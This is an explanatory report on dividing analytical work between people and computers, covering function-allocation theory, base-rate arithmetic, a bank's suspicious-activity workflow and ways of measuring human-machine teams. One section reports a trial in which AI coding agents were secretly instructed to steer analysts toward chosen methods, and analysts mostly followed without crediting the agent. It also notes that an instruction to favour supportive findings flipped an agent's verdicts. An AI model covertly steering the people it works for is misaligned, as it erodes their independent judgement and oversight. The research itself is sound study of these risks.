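# Dividing analytical work between people and computers in high-stakes decisions with large data volumes

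## Why people and computers share the work, and the ideas behind the split

Hospitals, armies, banks, courts and laboratories collect more data than their staff can read, so computers filter, rank and interpret it while people keep some of the judgement. Engineers and psychologists use the term function allocation for dividing a task between people and machines. The subject grew out of aviation and industrial process control, decades before software could read an X-ray, and much of its vocabulary still comes from those fields.

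*Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014), a National Research Council study from the US National Academies, concluded that in many fields collecting data was no longer the bottleneck and analysis lagged behind. It put uploads to Facebook at about 300 million images a day and cited reports that the US military generated terabytes of data in Iraq in a single day. At one second per image, looking through one day's Facebook uploads would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours without a break. These figures date from around 2012, but the conclusion still holds.

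When software does the first reading, a designer must decide what power the person keeps. With a human in the loop, the decision cannot take effect until a person acts. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes to some of its software. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. An example would be an air-defence system that fires at the end of a countdown unless its operator cancels.

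### The arithmetic of rare cases

How much work a filter leaves for people depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. It also depends on the filter's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a person or machine detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases they leave unflagged. Together, these three rates determine precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be true.

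Suppose a computer screens a million cases with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing sought is present | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Thing sought is absent | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 950 divided by 20,930, or 4.5%. Someone must sort about 21,000 alerts to find 950 true ones, with some 21 false alerts for each true one. At two minutes an alert that takes about 700 hours. The general formula is:

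precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When targets are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision in this example to only 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% (a specificity of 99.8%) would increase precision to 32%. The base rate matters just as much. If 1 case in 10 were positive, the original filter would reach a precision of 84%. A buyer can therefore learn little about the workload from a supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures without knowing how common the target is in the buyer's own data.

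The filter in the example is still useful, because true cases are 45 times as common among its alerts as in the raw data, and it cuts the reading people must do by 98%. But it cannot safely do the whole job alone. With a human on the loop, the machine would act wrongly on 19,980 cases unless somebody intervened in time. With a human in the loop, the 950 real cases wait in a queue with the false ones. Either way, a person has to sort through a large number of alerts that are mostly false, and the older literature on function allocation is largely about whether people can do such tasks well.

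### Lists, partnerships and levels

The literature on dividing work between people and computers starts with a plan for air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, ten American psychologists (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) considered four possible futures for the controller, from most to least automated: full automation, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing certain critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. To help choose among them, they compared people with the machines of the day.

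| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then wiping it completely |
| Keeping large stores of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
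| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Engineers came to know this as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and they said that cost, training and the upkeep of rarely used skills also mattered.

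The report that introduced the Fitts list gave its firmest advice on monitoring. People who watch equipment on which little happens become bored and inattentive, and someone who must take over in an emergency needs to have followed the situation beforehand. The report therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. It offered this as a hypothesis for further testing, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute it. Still, the report warned against a plan that is now common, in which software decides and a person watches.

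Nine years later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). He started from a record he had kept of his working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting data. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed that his choice of problems depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual capability.

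Licklider based a division of labour on this. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria, judge results and deal with very improbable situations. Computers would do the routine work between decisions and play a secondary role in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, so the 85% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of analysts in general. His contribution was to divide the work within a single piece of thinking, with the person and the computer taking turns many times an hour. He contrasted this with the large "semi-automatic" systems of his day, in which people mainly did what engineers had failed to automate.

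A scale for how much authority the computer holds, which both Fitts's list and Licklider's partnership lacked, came from work on underwater robots. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully autonomous machines did not yet exist, so engineers looked for intermediate arrangements. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and produced a scale of ten levels of automation. In the form that later writers use, the person does everything at level one. At the next few levels the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, which keeps the human in the loop. At level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, which puts the human on the loop. At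 higher levels it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level ten it ignores the person.

A single scale has an obvious weakness: a system can be highly automatic in one respect and barely automatic in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by separating four stages:

- acquiring information
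- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Each stage can have its own level of automation. A bank's fraud system might collect and score transactions with no human help and recommend a response, but leave it to an analyst to freeze an account. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. The secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

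The experimental support for such models is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested several levels of automation in a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the system selected the option, people had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation, but overall performance improved only slightly. Kaber later doubted that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, describing a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and observations of real operations. The four stages are still convenient for describing a system, but much less dependable for predicting how well it will work.

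### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at the same problem from the operator's side. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. She pointed out that these tasks are an arbitrary collection, and that often nobody has thought about how to support the person who performs them. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the difficult parts harder.

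In Bainbridge's account, operators of an automated plant mostly watch, and take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills and the ability to retrieve knowledge both deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for a long time may be an inexperienced one. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. In manually controlled plants, some came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators of automated plants have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may need the largest investment in training.

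People also struggle to monitor a computer. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log, the usual remedy, does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw a logical problem in asking staff to check decisions that were given to a computer because it makes them better than the staff do. The staff cannot follow the calculation at its own speed, and if their judgement was inadequate before, they have no good reason to prefer it now. They can only decide whether an output looks acceptable, unless the designer makes the computer work by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow.

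Bainbridge based this argument on studies of process plants and flight decks, and did not test it in a single experiment. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the same pattern in the workplace, a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The points about practice and checking apply well to reviewers of medical images or bank alerts, but those about manual control apply only loosely because these reviewers do not stabilise a chemical process. A reviewer who sees only the cases the software found difficult has no routine cases to learn from, and has to judge a system that may outperform the reviewer on average.

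The checking problem can be solved if the person has information the computer lacks. The National Academies committee considered this common because sensors and databases cannot cover every contingency, and sensors seldom measure exactly what the decision maker most needs to know. A doctor who has talked to the patient, or an investigator who has telephoned the account holder, brings new evidence. Someone who rereads a file the software has already processed adds much less, and is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it did not flag.

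Sidney Dekker and David Woods, researchers on human error and system safety, went further and rejected the practice of listing strengths at all. Their 2002 paper disputed the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, which a designer can exploit by substituting one for the other. They argued that giving a computer a task changes the work left to people, often in ways that nobody planned. They advised developers to ask how automation can become a good team player instead of asking "who does what". Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", but they kept the question of who does what.

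De Winter and Dodou (2011) gave the fullest defence of the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They granted that machines had overtaken people on some of its items, citing machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning and computers that recognise faces better than people in certain conditions. They also reported that Fitts himself, in 1962, had called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". But they argued that theories of teamwork are hard to prove wrong and do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. The cognitive engineer Gavan Lintern made a similar point in reply to Dekker and his colleagues, arguing that specialists who refuse to discuss allocation will not be taken seriously by the engineers who have to build something.

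De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a theory that explains which functions designers do automate, and said that its purpose was not to guide engineering decisions. An older verdict they quote fits a designer's needs better. In 1971, the human factors specialist David Meister called the list a useful starting point, "but only that". The two positions are compatible in practice. A designer can first sort the tasks by comparing people's strengths with those of current machines, rather than the machines of 1951. The designer then has to look at the job left to people and ask whether anyone could do it all day.

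By 2014, it was common to describe people and computers working together as teams. A National Research Council committee assessed research on how such teams can digest and act on large amounts of unstructured data, and reported findings without recommendations. It described three roles for software agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some autonomy. An agent could help one team member with that person's own task, help the whole team communicate and coordinate, or serve as an equal member, which the committee considered the hardest role for software to achieve. Citing a 2004 review of experiments, the committee suggested that help with coordination might benefit a human team more than help with individual tasks. It added that performance in most of these partnerships was limited by how much time people were able and willing to spend communicating with the software in terms both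 could use, not by computing power.

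## Break the decision into steps and assign each step

Tasks such as "detect money laundering" and "read the scan" are too large to assign to either a person or a machine. Each contains steps that differ in volume, speed and the harm a mistake can do, so a designer has to list the steps first. It is easiest to work backwards from the final product, such as a report or a diagnosis, to the raw records, asking at each point what step must come just before. Each step needs a verb, an input and an output. For example, "compare each payment with the customer's usual activity" takes in payments and produces alerts. A step that both finds something and decides what to do about it should become two steps, in line with the four-stage model.

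### Questions to ask about each step

- How many items pass through it? If reading a day's items would take more hours than the staff have, a machine has to go first and people can see only a selection.
- How fast must the answer come? A card payment has to clear or fail within seconds, so nobody can review it beforehand. A report due in 30 days leaves time for research.
- What does each kind of error cost, and can anyone undo it? A bank can release a payment it stopped by mistake, but it often cannot recover money that has left the country.
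- Is checking an answer cheaper than producing it? If so, a machine can draft and a person can check. If checking means redoing the work, a quick sign-off adds little.
- Does the step need information absent from the data? If so, someone who can obtain it should take part.
- Does it contain a choice of values? More data will not settle how many innocent customers a bank may investigate to catch one launderer. Somebody who answers for the result should decide.

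The answers often conflict. A step may involve both millions of items and a value judgment, so it seems to need both a machine and a person. Such a step is usually still too large. It can be split so that a person sets the rule once and a machine applies it to every item.

Some simple arithmetic helps to decide whether a person should check a machine's output. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

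where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices and corrects the error, L is the cost of an uncorrected error and c is the cost of one check. Suppose the machine is wrong 3% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, an uncorrected error costs $400 and a check costs $5. The average benefit is 0.03 × 0.6 × $400, or $7.20, so the check is worth making. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the benefit drops to $2.40 and the check loses money. The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change right answers to wrong ones. It also depends on d, which is a guess until someone measures it.

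### An example: from bank transactions to a report

US banks must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from illegal activity, that the customer is evading reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The manual for bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, divides the work into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing, and monitoring continuing activity. The table below splits these parts into smaller steps and applies the questions to each step. The volumes are invented figures for a medium-sized bank.

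| Step | Items a day | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds for unusual activity | A few a year | Compliance managers, using software to test options on old data | Trades missed crimes against intrusion on innocent customers |
| Collect transactions and match them to customers | 2,000,000 | Machine | Huge volume, and staff can correct a wrong match |
| Compare transactions with the thresholds and raise alerts | 2,000,000 | Machine | Nobody could read them all |
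| Gather the account history for each alert | 500 | Machine | Slow for people to do, quick for them to check |
| Close the alert or open an investigation | 500 | Person | A wrongly closed alert may never come back |
| Look for an innocent explanation | 50 | Person, using software to search | The explanation is often outside the bank's data |
| Decide whether to report | 15 | Person or committee | Needs judgement, and the customer cannot contest it |
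| Draft the report | 10 | Machine | Checking a draft against the file is faster than writing one |
| Check and file the report | 10 | Person, with software checking for empty fields | The bank cannot take back what the authorities have read |
| Track deadlines and repeat activity | All open cases | Machine | Dates follow fixed rules |
| Decide whether to keep the customer | A few | Person | Serious for the customer, and the police may want the account left open |

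The first step is easy to overlook because it happens before any transaction arrives. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day, which US banks must report anyway. It would miss launderers who split their deposits to stay below that limit, a crime known as structuring. A bank can instead look for cash amounts between $7,000 and $10,000, or for deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. These filters catch more launderers but also flag more shopkeepers who are depositing their takings. FFIEC expects managers to explain the thresholds they choose, restrict who can change them, and have someone independent test the software.

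Transaction records may lack the facts needed to find an innocent explanation. An inheritance or the sale of a house can make an account look very strange. For this reason, the 30-day deadline for filing a report (60 days if the bank has no suspect) starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the alert appears. FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators added that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the reporting rule. Software can find the amounts easily, but the customer's purpose is harder to establish. An analyst can ask a customer where a deposit came from, but must not reveal that the bank has filed a report.

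FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on the bank's process rather than on individual decisions. Even so, a regulator has let a bank automate part of this step. According to the law firm Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), the OCC, which supervises national banks, agreed in 2019 that the bank's plan to automate its reports on structuring, including the written narrative, was consistent with the law. The bank had promised "guardrails" to send higher-risk transactions to manual reviewers, and the OCC said it would review how well they worked. It refused to give the bank regulatory relief for the project.

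A single step can therefore have different owners for different kinds of case. Structuring leaves a recognisable pattern of cash amounts, so it suits automation better than, say, an odd series of transfers between two companies. The bank in the table could let software decide the clearest structuring cases and leave the rest to the committee.

### Four ways to share a decision

The table mostly gives people and machines different tasks and runs them one after another. The organisation scholar Phanish Puranam, in a short essay in the *Journal of Organization Design*, pointed out that this is only one of four arrangements. The person and the algorithm can do different tasks or the same task, and they can work in sequence or in parallel. Applied to the bank, the possibilities are:

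| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Software selects accounts, then an analyst investigates them | Software scores the payments while an analyst assesses the customer's documents, and the bank combines the two |
| The same task | Software judges whether a case is suspicious, then an analyst judges it again and has the final say | Software and analyst judge the case separately, and the bank combines their verdicts |

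Giving people and computers different tasks makes use of their different skills, and meta-analytic evidence gives this approach some support, though from few experiments. Having both do the same task can also improve a decision, because their errors may cancel out. If two estimates have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but this benefit shrinks to zero as ρ rises to 1. Puranam considered having both do the same task most useful where neither the person nor the algorithm is clearly better, and suggested that strategic decisions might remain in that category.

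The benefit depends on the analyst judging each case without seeing the software's result. An analyst who has already seen it will tend to share the software's errors, which raises ρ. Using both also takes an analyst's time on every case, so it suits the 15 filing decisions in the table far better than the 500 alerts.

The arrangement also determines what each side can learn. An analyst who works after a filter never learns what the cases it discarded look like. Both sides also need feedback on each step. If the bank hears only that a finished report was poor, neither the analyst nor the people who maintain the software can tell whether the selection, the investigation or the writing was at fault. Puranam compared this to two carpenters who learn only what their table sold for, and not that its surface was beautiful and its legs wobbled.

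### How much of a step to automate

After assigning a step, a designer still has to decide how much of it the machine should do. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more within a stage or took on later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

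More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (tau = 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (tau = −0.34 across nine). People also tended to understand the situation less well as automation increased (tau = −0.29). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The experiments showed no intermediate degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

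The trade-off was steepest where designs moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. The −0.90 comes from a subset of only six experiments, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown. Students were the operators in 14 of the 18 experiments.

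Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect more realistically in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear operators worked through procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Their understanding of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

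Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the software that guided the operators kept working, and working software may well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. They conceded that the 2014 analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and called the question open.

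The objection about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study does not refute the effect. Still, nobody has shown the effect in the kind of expert work where designers most want to apply it. A cautious designer can still use the idea when planning for software failure. For every step assigned to a machine, the plan should list the people who would do it by hand if the software failed and when they last practised. No such people exist for the two million transactions in the bank example, so the bank needs a plan for delaying or limiting payments instead.

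### Judgement hidden inside analysis

Analysis itself involves many choices, and some of them affect the answer. If the machine analyses and people choose, as Onnasch's results seem to suggest, the machine will still make some of those choices.

Three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, published a randomised trial of this in October 2026. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that 50 analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the programme or stop it. They also made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare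 or per unit of cost. A farmer short of land would answer that differently from one short of money.

The researchers secretly instructed each agent to favour a randomly selected option for each choice. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and had to give way if the evidence went against it. On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate ranged from 81% for the scope of the evaluation to 92% for the measure of productivity.

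Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent presented its arguments. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against their preference, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others.

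The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way, a gap of 18 percentage points. On the same scale, with a random preference, the 86% is equivalent to a gap of 2 × 0.86 − 1, or about 72 points. The agents therefore had roughly four times as much influence on the methods as on the conclusion. The researchers explained that the recommendation depended more on the calculated results and on a threshold of effectiveness set for the programme. In a sample of 50, the 18-point gap also amounts to only a few people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.069 for the effect on the recommendation in the main model, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

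The trial covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences. Both options were defensible each time, so following the agent was not an error. The agents may have helped. The median time was 65 minutes for the 50 analysts who used an agent and 90 minutes for the 11 who chose to work without one. Three of the 50 made serious mistakes of method, compared with six of the 11. But the 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

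A person was formally responsible for all four choices, but a coin flip largely determined them, which is a problem for a designer. In ordinary use, the model's tendencies would replace the coin flip. If many teams use the same model, their analyses may agree for that reason alone, and a reader could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

A reviewer who asks only whether a method is sound will approve either of two sound methods. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents repeatedly reanalysed data from a well-known economics paper, and AI reviewers judged their analyses methodologically sound in up to 99.5% of cases. The wording of the conclusion needs a separate check, because someone who compares only the numbers can miss a change in the verdict. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an instruction to select supportive findings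 left Claude Code's estimates essentially unchanged but flipped its verdicts.

Anthropic's researchers suggested asking for the specialist's opinion before the agent gives its own, having the agent argue for both options, and naming the decisions that people must make themselves. Asking first is probably not enough, because many analysts abandoned a preference they had already stated. Specifying the question before the analysis starts may help more. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this by telling agents exactly which causal effect to estimate and which variables were measured after the exposure, and concluded that such clear signals may reduce the influence of framing.

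Current tools make it easy to skip this step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval instead of asking about every action, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Approving a plan is a sensible use of a person's time, but a line such as "measure productivity" can leave the agent to choose between hectares and costs. A better plan would list each choice that could change the answer, along with its alternatives, and show the result for each alternative.

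### When software can check the reasoning

Mathematics allows a much cleaner division of work. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers can therefore know that the conclusion holds without trusting the proof's author or following thousands of lines of argument.

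People still have to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on to check that it is the right statement and assumes nothing extra. This is far less work than checking the proof, but it takes expertise. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, in which case the software will correctly verify a theorem other than the intended one.

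How much a proof achieves also depends on the exact statement it proves. The Millennium Prize problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, requires proving both that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that the lightest particle it predicts has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). A software-checked proof of the first part doesn't prove the second, so someone has to read the theorem to know which part it covers.

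A bank cannot copy this arrangement in full, because it has no formal definition of "suspicious" for software to check a case against. But software can check parts of the work, such as whether every amount, date and account number in a draft report matches the records. The reviewer can then focus on whether the report describes the customer's behaviour fairly.

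## Measure people, machine and the two together

Once a designer has assigned the steps, the organisation has to test whether the arrangement works better than the alternatives. This means scoring the person alone, the machine alone and the person using the machine on the same cases. Organisations often skip scoring the machine alone because they never planned to let it decide. Without that score, they cannot tell whether a disappointing joint result comes from a weak machine or from people using a strong one badly.

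In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 74% for physicians without the model and 76% for those with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, a strength that comparing the two groups of physicians would not have revealed.

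The three scores also let an organisation distinguish two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with the machine does better than the better of the two alone. If the law requires a human decision, augmentation may be all an organisation can aim for, and comparing the combined score with the machine's shows how much the requirement reduces accuracy. If an organisation is free to choose and doesn't achieve complementarity, the better of the two alone would do at least as well, so it needs another reason to combine them, such as accountability.

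### The agreement table

Averages do not show which cases a person and a machine each get right. Suppose both answer yes or no on 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 700 | 180 | 880 |
| Machine wrong | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 88% right and the person 76%. At least one of them is right in 940 cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 94%. In the other 60, both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. About 8% of the answers on which they agree are wrong (60 of 760).

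Now let the person see the machine's answer and make the final decision, and assume that nothing changes where the two agree. The number of correct decisions is

700 + 180k + 60r

where k is the share of the 180 cases in which the person keeps the machine's correct answer, and r is the share of the 60 cases in which the person rejects its wrong one. To beat the machine's 880, the person needs

r > (180 ÷ 60) × (1 − k)

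If k is 85%, the person throws away 27 correct answers. To come out ahead, the person must reject the machine's wrong answer in more than 27 of the 60 cases, or 45%. The bar rises quickly as k falls:

| Correct machine answers the person keeps (k) | Wrong machine answers the person must reject to draw level (r) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 15% |
| 85% | 45% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 67% | 100% |

If all errors are equally serious, overrides improve on the machine only when more than half of them are right. A manager can check this from a log of overrides once the true answers are known.

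The pair can beat the person alone much more easily than it can beat the machine. With k at 85%, the pair gets 853 cases right even if the person never catches a machine error, compared with 760 for the person alone. If the person catches 30% of the 60, the pair gets 871 right, which is 111 more than the person alone but nine fewer than the machine. This would look like a success in a pilot study that compared only the person's results with and without the machine. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would get 82% right on average, halfway between the person and the machine.

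### Setting up a fair test

The test needs a reference answer for each case. The best is a later fact that neither the people nor the machine influenced, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Often, though, the decision determines which cases get a known answer. A bank investigates only the accounts it suspects, and a hospital takes tissue samples only from patients who look ill. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the test counts every uninvestigated case as innocent, it will mark both the people and the machine correct for clearing cases that may have been guilty.

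A panel of experts can supply the reference answer instead. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, needed answers for 324 patients with chest X-rays, but many of the conditions had no definitive test. They asked five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. They repeated the analysis with a threshold of 30%, with the raw averages and with only the clear-cut cases, and got similar results. A panel's answer is still an opinion, so a high score means agreement with good experts. The panel must not see the machine's output, or its answers will drift towards the machine's. Any other information the panel has also affects the test. These five radiologists had the patients' clinical histories, which the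 machine did not, and this made the test harder for the machine.

Scoring a person with and without the machine on the same cases raises a problem of memory. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to deal with it:

- 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition, in random order. Nobody could remember a case, but nobody's two readings of one patient could be compared either.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings.
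- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the machine and then with it. This rules out any memory of the machine's answer, but a second look might help by itself.

The three designs gave similar results. Randomly assigning incoming cases to the person, the machine or both may be simpler in a live operation. Michelle Vaccaro, who studies how people and AI work together, recommends such experiments in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

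The mix of test cases should match the real work, but this is difficult when targets are rare. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains about one true case, and a machine that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The tester therefore has to add positive cases and correct for them afterwards. If half the test cases were positive, the filter from the earlier example would have a precision of 98%, compared with 4.5% in real use. It is safer to fill in one agreement table for positive cases and another for negative ones, scale each to the real base rate, and weight the errors by how serious they are. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test with added positives may overstate how well they perform.

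The sample usually has to be larger than people expect, because only the cases on which the pair and the machine differ help show which is better. Suppose k is 85% and r is 55%. In 1,000 cases, the person spoils 27 correct answers and repairs 33 wrong ones, a net gain of six. The standard error of that gain is about √(27 + 33), or nearly eight cases, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Detecting so small a gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 13,000 cases. A designer might reasonably decide that a gain this small does not justify a reviewer's time and test only for larger ones.

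The number of analysts matters as well as the number of cases, because testing two analysts on a thousand cases shows a lot about those two but little about their colleagues. It also helps to use one batch of cases to find out whether people or the machine perform better alone, and a separate batch to compare the better of them with the two together. If the same cases are used for both steps, the better performer's score may be partly luck, and the combination has to beat an inflated score.

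### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which parolees would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

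In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted an exception for rare, decisive facts that a formula leaves out. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. They warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many such exceptions. In the agreement table, acting on real exceptions raises r, while acting on imagined ones lowers k. With 180 cases in one cell and 60 in the other, a reviewer has three times as many chances to do harm as good.

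### What the pooled experiments found

Most of the older studies compared experts with formulas but did not test the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, the machine alone and the two together. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026.

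Experiments measure performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the pair averages 3.5 points less than the comparison, g is about −0.35.

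| | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 update, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

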